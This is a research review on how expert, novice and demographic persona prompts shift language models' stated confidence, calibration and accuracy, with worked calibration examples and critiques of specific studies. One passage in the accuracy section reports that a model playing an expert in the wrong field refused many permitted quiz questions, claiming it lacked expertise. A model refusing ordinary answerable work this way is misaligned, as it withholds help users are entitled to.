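# How assigned roles and personas shift language model confidence and calibration

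## Role prompts, stated confidence and calibration

A role prompt assigns a language model a persona, for example "You are an expert physicist" or "You are a first-year student". Personas can differ in occupation, expertise, personality or demographic group. A model can also output a confidence level for its answer, and researchers have measured how this stated confidence shifts when only the persona changes. Suppose a model states 90% confidence as an expert and 60% as a novice, but gets the same share of answers right in both roles. At most one of those figures can match its accuracy, so anyone relying on them needs to know which one does, if either.

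### Where role prompts go and why developers use them

Applications built on language models usually send the model a system message, which the developer writes to set the terms for the whole conversation, and a user message, which contains the question. OpenAI, which makes the GPT models, calls the system message a developer message, ranks it above the user's, and suggests opening it with an "Identity" section on the assistant's purpose and style. Anthropic's *Prompting best practices*, the guide to the Claude models, also puts the role in the system message and gives the example "You are a helpful coding assistant specializing in Python." A role can also go in the user message. In an earlier Anthropic guide, the sample user messages begin with lines such as "You are the General Counsel of a Fortune 500 tech company."

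Where information is placed in a prompt can matter. *Position is Power* (2025) found that demographic information about a user influenced larger models more when it was in the system prompt than in the user prompt. In *Prompt Design at Scale*, Eliav (2026) found that putting a list of 160 formatting rules in the system prompt helped two of five models, hurt two and made no difference to the fifth. Neither study used expert or novice roles, but both are a reason to check where each experiment put its role before comparing experiments.

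Developers like role prompts because they avoid the expense of fine-tuning (further training). *When Does Persona Prompting Actually Help?* (2026) describes them as a way to get domain-specific behavior without it. *From Prompts to Templates* (Mao, He and Chen, 2025) analyzed 2,163 prompt templates from open-source applications and treated "Profile/Role" as one of seven standard components, although task instructions, context, output format and constraints all appeared more often. Anthropic's earlier guide listed "Enhanced accuracy" first among the reasons for assigning a role. Its current guide says only that a role focuses "behavior and tone". Research findings on whether roles make answers more accurate are mixed.

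### Two ways to read a model's confidence

Stated confidence is what a model reports when someone asks for it. A plain prompt would be:

> Which planet has the shortest year? Give your best guess and the probability, between 0 and 1, that it is correct.

Token-probability confidence requires no such request. The prompt can be an ordinary multiple-choice question:

> Which planet has the shortest year? A) Venus B) Mercury C) Mars D) Earth. Reply with one letter.

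The experimenter looks up the probabilities that the model assigned to the four letters as its next token and rescales them to sum to one. If B has 0.72 and the other three letters total 0.08, confidence in B is 0.72/0.80, or 0.90. For free-text answers, a common score is the geometric mean of the probabilities of the answer's tokens, which keeps answers from scoring low merely because they are long.

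*Same Answer, Different Confidence* (Kim and Kang, 2026) held each answer and its stated confidence fixed and changed only the text before the answer when measuring its token probabilities. Across five open models and four question sets, average token-probability confidence rose from 0.149 after a bare question to 0.732 after the prompt that had produced the answer. In 8 of 20 settings, the change also reversed which was better calibrated, token-probability or stated confidence. These results do not support treating token probabilities as the model's real confidence and the stated number as a report of it. A role prompt also comes before the answer, so token-probability confidence may well change with the role too.

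Stated confidence also varies with the wording of the request. In *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026) kept the answers to 99 trivia questions fixed and asked Claude Sonnet 5 and a DeepSeek model for their confidence in differently worded but equivalent ways. Stated confidence shifted by 0.043 to 0.084 on average, which moved 4% to 9% of the answers across a cut-off of 0.8. A role effect of a few points is therefore no larger than the effect a paraphrase can have. Calibration can also depend on language. *Equal Difficulty, Unequal Confidence* (2026) found that the two kinds of confidence were about equally well calibrated on an English knowledge test, but that stated confidence was clearly worse calibrated on the same test in African languages.

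Stated confidence is still the measure to study for most practical purposes. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026) point out in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* that users and downstream programs see only the generated text, and that many commercial models do not expose token probabilities.

### Measures of accuracy, calibration and discrimination

Take $N$ answers. Let $y_i$ be 1 if answer $i$ is right and 0 if it is wrong, and let $c_i$ be the confidence in it, between 0 and 1. Accuracy is the share of right answers, and the confidence gap is average confidence minus accuracy:

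$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} y_i, \qquad \text{gap} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} (c_i - y_i)$$

A positive gap is overconfidence and a negative one is underconfidence.

Calibration asks for more than a gap of zero. Of the answers given with 70% confidence, 70% should be right, and likewise at every other level. Expected calibration error (ECE) checks this by sorting the answers into bins $B_1, \dots, B_M$ by confidence, often ten bins of equal width, and averaging the distance between confidence and accuracy in each:

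$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\bigl|\text{conf}(B_m) - \text{acc}(B_m)\bigr|$$

The Brier score skips the bins and takes the squared error of every single answer:

$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} (c_i - y_i)^2$$

A perfect Brier score is zero. It is a proper scoring rule, so a model gets its best expected score by stating its true chance of being right.

Discrimination is a separate matter: how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. The usual measure, AUROC, is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting one half:

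$$\text{AUROC} = P(c^{+} > c^{-}) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,P(c^{+} = c^{-})$$

Here $c^{+}$ is the confidence in the right answer and $c^{-}$ is the confidence in the wrong one. A value of 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. The value depends only on the order of the confidences, so adding the same amount to all of them does not change it, as Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense note.

### A worked example with two roles

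A hypothetical model answers 40 of 50 easy questions correctly and 20 of 50 hard ones. It gives the same answers under an expert role and a novice role, and only its stated confidence changes.

| | Expert | Novice |
|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence, easy questions (80% right) | 95% | 65% |
| Stated confidence, hard questions (40% right) | 81% | 51% |
| Accuracy | 60% | 60% |
| Average confidence | 88% | 58% |
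| Confidence gap, in points | +28 | −2 |
| ECE, in points | 28 | 13 |
| Brier score | 0.295 | 0.217 |
| AUROC | 0.71 | 0.71 |

With ten bins, the easy and hard questions land in different bins under each role. The expert's confidence is 15 points too high on the easy questions and 41 too high on the hard ones, which averages to an ECE of 28, the same as the gap because both errors point the same way. The novice's is 15 points too low on the easy questions and 11 too high on the hard ones. Those errors nearly cancel in the gap, which comes to −2, but ECE counts both and comes to 13. Anyone who looked at the gap alone would call the novice almost perfectly calibrated. (ECE has a weakness of its own here. With just two bins, split at 50%, the novice's 65% and 51% would fall together and its ECE would drop to 2.)

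Under the Brier score, each of the expert's 40 right answers on easy questions scores (0.95 − 1)² = 0.0025 and each of the 10 wrong ones scores 0.95² = 0.9025, for an average of 0.1825. The expert averages 0.4081 on the hard questions, so its overall score is 0.295. The novice also averages 0.1825 on the easy questions, since confidence that is 15 points too low raises the score as much as confidence that is 15 points too high. Its whole advantage comes from the hard questions, where it averages 0.2521.

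AUROC is the share of pairs of one right and one wrong answer in which the right answer has the higher confidence, with ties counted as half. Sixty right answers and forty wrong ones make 2,400 pairs. In 1,200 of them, the right answer is to an easy question and the wrong one is to a hard question, so the right answer has the higher confidence. In another 1,000, both answers come from the same group and tie, which adds 500. In the last 200, the right answer is to a hard question and has the lower confidence. The total is 1,700 out of 2,400, or 0.71, and it is the same whether confidence on the easy questions is 95% or 65%.

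The change of role shifted the level of confidence by 30 points without changing the ranking. The level matters when a program uses a threshold. One that accepts answers at 80% or above would accept all 100 of the expert's answers, including 40 wrong ones, and none of the novice's. Tests of measurement invariance address whether such a shift is in the model's confidence or only in how the model reports it. A measure is invariant if it relates to what it measures in the same way in every condition.

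A low ECE doesn't guarantee that a model's stated confidence is useful. Cacioli (2026), in *Do LLMs Know What They Know?*, gives the example of a model that reports 90% confidence on everything and is right 90% of the time. Its ECE is zero, but its AUROC is 0.5 because it reports the same confidence for right and wrong answers, so a user can't tell which ones to trust.

In practice, a model's stated probabilities can be wrong on average and still usefully rank problems by how likely it is to solve them. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues, 2026), GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra picked open conjectures in geometry that it gave itself at least a 50% chance of settling. On the 87 problems that remained after an audit, its average stated probability was 61.7%, but it solved only 10.3%, for an ECE of 0.513 and a Brier score of 0.351. Its AUROC was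 still 0.714, and the 17 problems with the highest confidence included four of the nine it solved. With only nine successes, the AUROC is a rough estimate, but the overconfidence is far too large to be chance.

### The baseline without assigned roles

To measure what a role does, we need to know how models behave without one. In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) preregistered their analysis and tested 11 models on six sets of questions. Five were reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, including GPT-o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The other six were chat models such as GPT-4o and Llama 3.1. On multiple-choice questions, each model gave a probability for every option, and the probability on its favored option counted as its stated confidence. None of the prompts assigned a level of expertise, but all opened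 with "You are a helpful assistant", so the baseline is a generic assistant role rather than no role at all.

Overall, Michael and colleagues report average stated confidence of 88% and accuracy of 79%. (Weighting their per-model results by the number of questions gives about 81% and 72%, the same nine-point gap.) The results vary widely between question sets. The figures below are simple averages over the 11 models.

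| Question set | Task | Accuracy | Stated confidence | Gap, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SciQ | science multiple choice | 96% | 91% | −5 |
| SAT-EN | reading comprehension | 94% | 82% | −12 |
| BoolQ | true-or-false trivia | 82% | 92% | +10 |
| LSAT-AR | logic puzzles | 59% | 84% | +25 |
| LifeEval | predicting age at death | 53% | 61% | +7 |
| HaluEval | judging a supplied answer | 52% | 69% | +17 |

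Models were underconfident on the two easiest sets and overconfident on the rest. Psychologists call this pattern the hard-easy effect and have known of it in people since the 1970s. Difficulty depends on the model. On the logic puzzles, Gemini 2.5 Pro was right 97% of the time with a stated confidence of 98%, while the smallest Llama was right 34% of the time with a stated confidence of 89%.

Comparing question sets mixes difficulty with subject matter, so Michael and colleagues built LifeEval to vary difficulty alone. The test gives a model an American's sex and an age the person has already reached. The model guesses the age at death and states how likely the guess is to fall within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. Official life tables supply the true probability for any guess. Models stated an average probability of 34.2% for the one-year range, where the true figure was 9.6%, and 80.5%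 for the 20-year range, where it was 92.0%. Some models had probably memorized the tables, but the overconfidence at one year and underconfidence at 20 remained when the researchers kept only answers that showed no sign of memorization.

They favor a statistical explanation: confidence falls as questions get harder, but by less than accuracy does. The invented model above has this flaw under both roles, since its accuracy drops 40 points from easy to hard questions while its stated confidence drops 14. Reasoning models did better on LifeEval, where their stated confidence had a correlation of 0.94 with the true probability, compared with 0.48 for chat models.

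Whether a role improves calibration can depend on how hard the test is. For example, a novice role that lowered stated confidence by 30 points on every answer would move the average gap from +25 to −5 on the logic puzzles, and from −5 to −35 on SciQ.

The 11 models are old now, and not all newer ones are overconfident. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) found Claude Opus 4.6 underconfident in all four of its question categories. On a small chart-reading quiz in *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (Sánchez, 2026), Claude Fable 5 stated 89% confidence and was right 97% of the time, while Gemini 3.1 Pro stated 98% and was right 84% of the time. *Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection* (2026) reports clear overconfidence in two GPT-6 models that judged whether texts contained fabrications.

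Recent tests still show overconfidence rising with task difficulty. In *Beyond Confidence* (2026), the confidence gap was larger on hard tasks than on standard ones for all 12 models, and Claude's rose from −2.5 points to +19.6. *Blind Spots* (2026) asked models to predict their success at command-line tasks before starting. On the harder of two benchmarks, every model's predicted success rate was lower, but it fell by less than the actual rate, so overconfidence grew by two to three points. Question format may also contribute. *BAS* (2026) found ECE near zero for large models on multiple-choice medical questions, but between 49% and 84% for all the models it tested on short factual questions without answer options.

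## Expert and layman roles on science questions

In *Do Language Models Mirror Human Confidence?*, Xu, Wen and colleagues (2025) had language models answer science questions as an expert, a layman and a "randomly chosen person", and collected estimates of how many questions each could answer correctly. The estimates were high for the expert and low for the layman, but accuracy stayed about the same. Xu and colleagues concluded that a persona biases a model's confidence. Their prompts also allow a simpler explanation, that the models may have been predicting how a layman would do rather than rating their own answers.

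The three main models were Llama-3-70B, Claude 3 Sonnet and GPT-4o, released between February and May 2024. Some results also cover four other models, the newest from September 2024. Nobody seems to have repeated the expert and layman test on newer models, so the size of the effect in current models is unknown.

### Estimating a score before answering

Xu and colleagues based their design on a 2008 study of overconfidence in people by the psychologist Don Moore and the economist Paul Healy, which also used groups of ten questions. They drew nine sets of multiple-choice questions from two tests, covering physics, chemistry and biology at three levels. The high-school and college questions came from MMLU, and the harder ones came from GPQA, written by people who held or were working toward a PhD.

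Before testing any roles, the researchers needed a way to get confidence from a model. They call theirs answer-free confidence estimation (AFCE), and it works like this:

1. The model reads ten questions and estimates how many it can answer correctly, from 0 to 10. It gives no answers.
2. In a separate prompt, the model gets the same ten questions and replies with option letters only.
3. The experimenter marks the letters. If the estimate was 6 and four answers were right, confidence is 60%, accuracy is 40% and the confidence gap is +20 points.
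4. Once the model has gone through every group in the set, the experimenter calculates ECE from the estimates and the marks.

The researchers compared AFCE with five other methods. In the plain method, the model answers one question and states its confidence in the same reply. In the top-k method, it lists several guesses with a probability for each. The sampling method draws three answers to a question and bases confidence partly on how much they agree. In the quiz method, the model answers ten questions and estimates how many it got right, all in one reply. The fifth is token-probability confidence, which they report for Llama only.

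The table gives the average ECE over the nine question sets, in percentage points. Lower is better.

| Method | Llama-3-70B | Claude 3 Sonnet | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 27.0 | 33.2 | 23.2 |
| Top-k | 17.2 | 16.3 | 21.7 |
| Sampling | 34.4 | 40.4 | 29.0 |
| Token probability | 16.7 | – | – |
| Quiz | 24.7 | 38.7 | 17.9 |
| AFCE | 14.5 | 13.8 | 13.2 |

These averages come from the results for each set, because several of the published averages are wrong. In particular, those for Claude 3 and GPT-4o are swapped. Xu and colleagues report that GPT-4o's ECE was 58.4% lower than with the plain method, but that figure is Claude 3's, and GPT-4o's reduction was 43%.

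AFCE has the lowest average for all three models. However, it gives one estimate for each group of ten questions, so the estimate can be right for the group even if the model can't identify which of its answers are wrong. The plain method gives an estimate for every question. The quiz method is the closest comparison because it also gives one estimate for ten questions, and AFCE did better than the quiz method too.

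GPT-4o's improvement came from lower confidence on harder questions. On college physics, its confidence was 88% with both the quiz method and AFCE. On GPQA physics, it was 71% with the quiz method and 58% with AFCE, while accuracy was about 41% with both. From high-school biology, one of the two easiest sets, to GPQA chemistry, the hardest, its accuracy fell by about 56 points. Its confidence fell by 30 points with the quiz method and 48 with AFCE, so AFCE made confidence follow difficulty more closely.

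For Llama and Claude, the gain seems to come more from a general lowering of confidence. Their estimates varied little with difficulty, and lower estimates improved calibration on hard questions but worsened it on easy ones. On college biology, where both models were right about 90% of the time, ECE was 1.4 for Llama and 4.2 for Claude under the plain method, and 17.1 for both under AFCE.

A model can have a low ECE here even when its confidence doesn't track its accuracy. Xu and colleagues found that one of the four additional models, Llama-3.2-90B, gave an average estimate under AFCE of exactly eight out of ten on seven of the nine sets and close to eight on the other two. Its accuracy ranged from 33% to 95%. On high-school biology, its accuracy happened to be 80.3%, so its ECE was only 1.0. On GPQA chemistry, the same estimate of eight produced an ECE of 46.7. ECE also doesn't show whether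 a model is overconfident or underconfident, which is why Michael and colleagues report overconfidence separately.

There are also few group estimates. The percentages for GPQA biology are consistent with a set of 70 questions, which in groups of ten would give seven estimates per model. When Xu and colleagues cut the groups from ten questions to five, GPT-4o's average ECE rose from 13.2 to 17.2 under AFCE and from 17.9 to 23.5 under the quiz method, so AFCE remained better calibrated. Shuffling the questions made almost no difference.

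AFCE can also overcorrect. On 100 short factual questions without answer options, GPT-4o was right 31% of the time with the plain method and stated 87% confidence. With AFCE, it was right 36% of the time and its confidence was 25%. (Xu and colleagues give an ECE of 6 for that result. ECE can't be smaller than the size of the confidence gap, which is 11 points, so at least one of the figures is wrong.)

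Xu and colleagues suggest that leaving out the answers helps because producing an answer takes over the model's reasoning, so that it falls back on a standard level of confidence, but they didn't test this explanation. There is still little research on models' confidence before they answer, and *Confidence Before Answering* (2026) describes the area as "relatively underexplored".

### The expert, the layman and the randomly chosen person

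For the role experiment, Xu and colleagues again used separate prompts for answers and confidence. The answer prompt began "You are a", followed by the role. In the confidence prompt, they described someone called A as, for example, an expert in physics, rather than giving the model the role, and asked how many of the ten questions A could answer correctly. The main text describes the model as adopting the persona for both tasks, and only the templates in the appendix show the change from "you" to "A".

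They then calculated an overplacement score for each persona:

$$\text{overplacement} = (\text{conf}_{\text{persona}} - \text{acc}_{\text{persona}}) - (\text{conf}_{\text{self}} - \text{acc}_{\text{self}})$$

The second bracket is the model's own confidence gap without a role. Psychologists use "overplacement" to mean overrating oneself compared with others. Here the sign is reversed, so a positive score means that the model overrates the persona more than it overrates itself.

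All three models had positive scores for the expert and negative scores for the layman. For the randomly chosen person, GPT-4o and Llama had negative scores and Claude's was close to zero. Accuracy stayed "relatively consistent" across the roles.

Xu and colleagues published the scores for each role only as charts, but they give exact figures for GPT-4o without a role. On GPQA physics, its confidence was 57.8% and its accuracy 41.1%. As a hypothetical example, suppose that its accuracy stays the same in every role, and that it estimates an expert would get 90% right and a layman 30%.

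| | Confidence | Accuracy | Gap, in points | Overplacement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o without a role | 57.8% | 41.1% | +16.7 | |
| Expert (invented confidence) | 90% | 41.1% | +48.9 | +32.2 |
| Layman (invented confidence) | 30% | 41.1% | −11.1 | −27.8 |

When accuracy is equal, the two accuracy terms cancel and the score is the difference in confidence, which is 90 − 57.8 for the expert and 30 − 57.8 for the layman. The layman's "accuracy" is GPT-4o's accuracy when told it is a layman, and the calculation includes no real experts or laymen. If real laymen can only guess on these four-option questions, they will get about 25% right. The invented estimate of 30% would then be five points too high for them, although by the formula it is 11 points too low.

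The comparison with the model itself has another weakness. Xu and colleagues used "you" when they asked a model about its own score, but for a persona they wrote "A" and told the model to consider A's ability. This change in wording could account for part of the difference. The comparison between the expert and the layman is safer evidence because only the name of the role changes.

Even so, each role had a single wording, and it's unclear whether "a novice" or "someone who never studied physics" would have had the same effect as "a layman". The effect of wording varies a lot between studies. *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (2026) compared stated confidence under two answer formats and found a correlation of just 0.126. In *Look It Up* (2025), two phrasings of the request gave correlations of 0.84 to 0.88 for GPT-5 and Claude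 Sonnet on 100 questions, perhaps because the phrasings were nearly synonymous. Average confidence can still shift when the correlation is high, since adding 20 points to every number doesn't change a correlation. To separate the effect of a role from the effect of its wording, an experiment would need to compare average confidence across several wordings of each role.

### Race, gender and age

Xu and colleagues also tested demographic personas with AFCE. The template combined a race (White, Black, Asian or Hispanic), a gender (male, female or non-binary) and one of four age groups. This time, both prompts used "you" for the model, which answered the questions as, for example, an Asian woman aged 18 to 24, and estimated how many "you" could answer.

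Accuracy changed little between personas, so nearly all the variation in the confidence gap came from confidence. Llama and Claude were underconfident for every group, and more so for some than others:

- **Gender:** Both models were most underconfident as women.
- **Age:** They were more underconfident in the youngest group (18–24) and the oldest (55 and over) than in the two between.
- **Race:** Llama was most underconfident as an Asian person, and Claude as a White or Asian one.

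The paper is inconsistent about race. Its introduction describes the Asian persona as more confident than the others, but its results and conclusion describe it as underconfident.

GPT-4o's gaps were much more even, with almost no difference by gender or age and small differences by race. Xu and colleagues take this as a sign of less bias, so they recommend the model for social science research. But they also describe Gemma2-9B and Mixtral-8x7B as more biased because their gaps were large in every group. Large gaps in every group are evidence of general overconfidence, while demographic bias would appear in the differences between groups. Gemma was overconfident even without a persona, with 72% confidence and 34% accuracy on GPQA physics.

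GPT-4o responded strongly to expertise and hardly at all to demographics. A good forecaster would do the same, since a physicist will outscore a layman on physics questions, while race is a very weak predictor of anyone's score. The wording could also have contributed, because Xu and colleagues tested expertise only with "A" and demographics only with "you".

### Whose score is the model estimating?

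Xu and colleagues see the role results as a fault in the model's confidence. They write that expert personas can easily inflate a model's confidence, and that answering and estimating confidence seem to be distinct processes. On this view, the model has some confidence in its own answers, and the word "layman" lowers it without good reason.

The other explanation is that the number the model gives is an estimate of how a layman would do. A low number is then appropriate for physics questions. The mismatch arises because the model still answers the questions at its full ability, and so does better than a layman would. In the expert role, the model does worse than the expert it describes. A real physicist might well get nine out of ten on GPQA physics, but GPT-4o got about four.

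The wording of the expertise test clearly favors this explanation. The model had to estimate A's score, so its estimate can't be evidence of confidence in its own answers. Xu and colleagues had already described the comparison this way in the abstract of a 2024 workshop version, *Mitigating Overconfidence in Large Language Models*, which refers to models' "assessment of experts and laymen".

The demographic test is more ambiguous because "You are a woman aged 55 or over; how many can you answer?" could be a question about the model or about the woman. Llama and Claude were underconfident in every demographic role, which makes sense if they were predicting human scores, because most people would do worse than these models on college chemistry. The differences by gender and age would then still reflect stereotypes, but about how well people do on science tests.

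Newer research supports the idea that answers can be too good for a role. *"Act Like a 5th Grader" is Not Enough* (2026) had models take a reading test as Norwegian fifth-graders. Real pupils got 69% right, while GPT-5.4 got 97% and Gemini-3.7-Flash got 99%. *Too Smart for Its Own Good?* (2026) uses the term "competence leakage" for when a model playing a learner shows knowledge or reasoning the learner should not have. *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?* (2025) also found that models could not suppress their knowledge when playing struggling students.

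That last study also raises a problem for the forecasting explanation, because the models were poor at predicting which questions real students find difficult, and larger models were not reliably better. A model's stated confidence may therefore be a forecast about laymen and still be wrong. Xu and colleagues had no scores from real laymen or experts on the same questions, so their data can't show whether the forecasts were accurate.

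Either way, the confidence number misleads a program that uses it to decide whether to trust an answer, but the fix depends on the cause. If the model is estimating the layman's score, a developer can ask for its confidence in the answers instead. If the role really lowers the model's confidence in its own answers, a clearer question won't help, and the developer has to drop the role or correct the numbers afterward.

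An experiment could distinguish the two explanations by keeping the role fixed and changing whose score the model estimates. Every prompt would begin "You are a layman in physics", and the model would answer the ten questions in that role. Suppose, as in the example above, that the model estimates its own score at about six without a role and three as a layman.

| Question, in the layman role | If the model is forecasting a layman's score | If the role lowers confidence in its own answers |
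|---|---|---|
| How many can you answer correctly? | about 3 | about 3 |
| How many of the answers you give will match the answer key? | about 6 | about 3 |

The usual question can't distinguish between the two explanations, because both predict a low number. The question about the answer key can if the model takes it literally, but the model might stay in character and say what a layman would say about his own answers. *Can LLMs Ignore What They Know?* (2026) makes a similar objection to asking a persona whether it knows something, because the reply comes from the same simulation that the researcher is trying to check. A further prompt could tell the model to set the character aside and estimate how many of the same ten answers are right. If the estimate went from three back to six, the role would have changed what the model was reporting, and the right prompt could still elicit its confidence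 in the answers.

A stronger test would work however the model interprets the question, but it would need a confidence estimate for each question, which AFCE doesn't provide. *LLM Microscope* (2025) has a suitable prompt, in which the model rates its ability to answer a single question from 0 to 100 without answering it. The experimenter would collect these ratings with the model in the layman role and give the same questions to real laymen. The useful questions are those the model gets right and most laymen get wrong. If the model is forecasting laymen's scores well, it will give those questions some of its lowest ratings. If the role merely takes 30 points off its own confidence, they will still rank near the top.

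## Whether assigned roles change accuracy

If a layman role makes a language model worse at physics, its stated confidence should fall too. The role distorts confidence only if confidence and accuracy change by different amounts. If both fall by 30 points, the gap between them stays the same.

Xu and colleagues described accuracy as "relatively consistent" across the roles they tested. Larger studies partly support this. Expert roles had no consistent effect on the accuracy of commercial models from 2024 and 2025, but playing a toddler often lowered it. Some small open models became much less accurate under almost any persona.

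### Experts, laypeople and toddlers

The most direct test is *Playing Pretend* (Basil, Shapiro and colleagues, 2025), a Wharton School study that gave hard multiple-choice questions to GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, o3-mini, o4-mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Flash. The questions were the 198 in GPQA Diamond, on which people with PhDs in the relevant field get about 65% right, and 300 on engineering, law and chemistry from MMLU-Pro, which has ten options per question. Each model answered every question 25 times under each prompt.

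There were twelve prompts. One assigned no role, although the system message still called the model "a very intelligent assistant". Eight made it a "world-class expert" in a field such as physics, law or history. The other three gave it little knowledge:

- **Layperson:** "You are a layperson with no special training in this subject."
- **Child:** a young child who is sometimes muddled about the world.
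- **Toddler:** a child of four who believes in a moon made of cheese.

Basil and colleagues found that no expert role reliably improved any model's accuracy on GPQA Diamond. Models assigned a physics expert role did no better on physics questions than they did without a role, and other experts matched to the question's subject didn't help either. On MMLU-Pro, expert roles helped only Gemini 2.0 Flash. Its largest reported gain was 8.9 points as an engineering expert (95% confidence interval 3.3 to 14.8). There were also nine significant drops in accuracy on MMLU-Pro.

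The low-knowledge roles hurt accuracy more. On GPQA Diamond, o4-mini did worse in all three roles, and GPT-4o did significantly worse as a toddler. On MMLU-Pro, Gemini 2.0 Flash did worse as a toddler and as a layperson. Knowledge at Wharton's *Why You Shouldn't Ask Chatbots to Act Like an Expert* reports that the toddler role reduced accuracy in four of the six models. Wharton's *Stop Telling AI Who to Be* reports that the effect of the layperson role, the closest to Xu and colleagues' layman, varied by model.

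In one exception, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 9.8 points higher on GPQA Diamond when assigned the role of a young child (interval 2.9 to 16.4). Basil and colleagues treat this as a quirk of the model. It could also be chance, since a study that makes dozens of comparisons will usually find a few significant differences even if no role has any effect.

A role can also change whether a model answers at all. When assigned the role of an expert in the wrong field, Gemini 2.5 Flash refused an average of 10.56 out of 25 attempts per question, usually on the grounds that it lacked the expertise. If refusals count as wrong answers, accuracy in that role can't exceed 58%, even if every answer it gives is correct. If refusals are excluded, the remaining answers may be to easier questions. A study of confidence would have to choose between these two methods, because a refusal comes with no confidence in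 an answer.

### Why "no significant difference" doesn't mean equal accuracy

In the Wharton study, accuracy with most expert roles did not differ significantly from the baseline. However, a test with too few questions often fails to detect a real difference.

Take 198 questions, each asked once under each of two roles. Suppose that 10% of them, about 20, change between right and wrong, with equal numbers in each direction. Both roles then have exactly the same score. To find the uncertainty, Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends working with the difference on each question, which here is +1, 0 or −1. If $p_d$ is the share of questions that change and $n$ is the number of questions, the standard error of the difference in accuracy is about

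$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p_d}{n}} = \sqrt{\frac{0.10}{198}} \approx 0.022$$

or 2.2 points. The 95% confidence interval runs from −4.4 to +4.4 points, so one role could easily be 3 points better than the other. With 70 questions, about the size of Xu and colleagues' GPQA biology set, the standard error would be 3.8 points.

An equivalence test starts from the opposite assumption, that the roles differ by more than a stated amount, and asks whether the data rule this out. The usual version is called TOST, for "two one-sided tests":

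1. Before looking at the results, the researcher chooses a margin, the largest difference that would be too small to matter. Suppose it is 3 points.
2. One test checks whether the data rule out a true difference of +3 points or more, at the 5% level.
3. A second test does the same for −3 points or less.
4. If both succeed, the roles are equivalent within 3 points.

This amounts to checking that the 90% confidence interval lies entirely inside the margin. In the example, that interval is ±3.7 points, so the test fails even though the two scores are identical. For an 80% chance of passing when the roles really are equal, the researcher would need about 950 questions:

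$$n = \frac{(1.645 + 1.282)^2 \, p_d}{m^2} = \frac{8.57 \times 0.10}{0.03^2} \approx 950$$

Here $m$ is the margin, and the two constants come from the normal distribution. Halving the margin quadruples the number of questions.

Singh (2026), in *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, applied this reasoning to claims that a compressed model is as good as the original, and found that none of 16 such claims had a numerical margin set in advance. For a margin of 2 points, Singh calculates that a typical comparison needs 749 questions from GPQA and 2,164 from MMLU. These counts are too low because Singh's formula uses 0.84, which suits a single one-sided test, instead of the 1.282 used above. An equivalence test has to pass on both sides, and with Singh's counts it does so only about 60% of the time, rather than the intended 80%. The corrected counts are roughly 1,040 and 3,000. MMLU needs more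 questions, even though it is easier, because more answers changed between the two versions of a model (14%, compared with 4.8% on GPQA). Role prompts may change a different share of answers, so a researcher would have to measure that share first.

Some studies of language models use equivalence tests. *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026) applied one with a margin of 2 points to 1,037 questions from older law-school admission tests, but not to a single official test, because its 77 questions were too few. A difference can be statistically significant and still fall within the margin. In *NOLLI* (2026), which compares puzzles in English and Korean, four models had significant differences of up to 4.8 points, but all passed an equivalence test with a margin of 10 points. That margin would be too wide for a study in which a role changes stated confidence by only 5 points.

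### What repeated runs add

The Wharton study asked every question 25 times, which gives a much better estimate of how a model does on those particular questions but helps less in estimating how it would do on similar ones.

The formula for the variance of the measured difference, adapted from Miller's, has a term for each:

$$\text{Var}(\hat{d}) = \frac{1}{n}\left(\text{Var}(\delta_i) + \frac{\text{E}[\sigma_i^2]}{K}\right)$$

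Here, $\delta_i$ is the role's true effect on question $i$, $\sigma_i^2$ is the random run-to-run variation in the difference, and $K$ is the number of runs. More runs shrink only the second term.

In the example with 198 questions, the 20 changes could all be random, with a different 20 changing on each run. Averaging 25 runs would then cut the standard error from 2.2 points to about 0.4. If the role instead reliably changed the answers to the same 20 questions, every run would give the same result and the standard error would stay at 2.2 points. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) calls this remaining uncertainty "data noise" and notes that it can't be reduced on a fixed set of questions.

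In the Wharton results, the interval for Gemini 2.5 Flash as a young child extended almost 7 points on each side, despite 4,950 answers per prompt. Random variation between runs could account for about 2 points at most, even if every answer had a 50% chance of being correct. The rest must come from differences between questions. If the intervals for other roles were similar, an expert role could have changed accuracy by 5 points without a statistically significant result.

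Basil and colleagues also found that roles could strongly affect accuracy on individual questions while barely changing the average. This matters for confidence because two roles with the same average accuracy may get different questions right. Discrimination could then change too, and comparing average accuracy would not reveal the change.

### Larger losses in small open models

Hu, Rostami and Thomason (2026), in *Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy*, found that expert personas lowered accuracy by more than sampling noise would explain. They tested small open models on all 14,042 MMLU questions. In their main comparison, accuracy was 71.6% without a persona, 68.0% with a label of about five tokens, such as "You are a mathematician", and 66.3% with a persona description of about 150 tokens.

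Results varied widely between models. In the table, "matched" means the persona that Hu and colleagues assigned to each subject area, and "average persona" is the mean over 12 personas, including a critic and a safety monitor. The last two models are versions of Llama and Qwen further trained on the output of DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model.

| Model | No persona | Empty system message | Matched persona | Average persona |
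|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 71.7% | 71.3% | 69.0% | 66.9% |
| Mistral-7B | 59.8% | – | 58.4% | 58.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 68.4% | 64.0% | 46.3% | 49.1% |
| R1-Llama-8B | 53.1% | 51.0% | 50.5% | 49.5% |
| R1-Qwen-7B | 52.6% | 51.5% | 34.4% | 35.1% |

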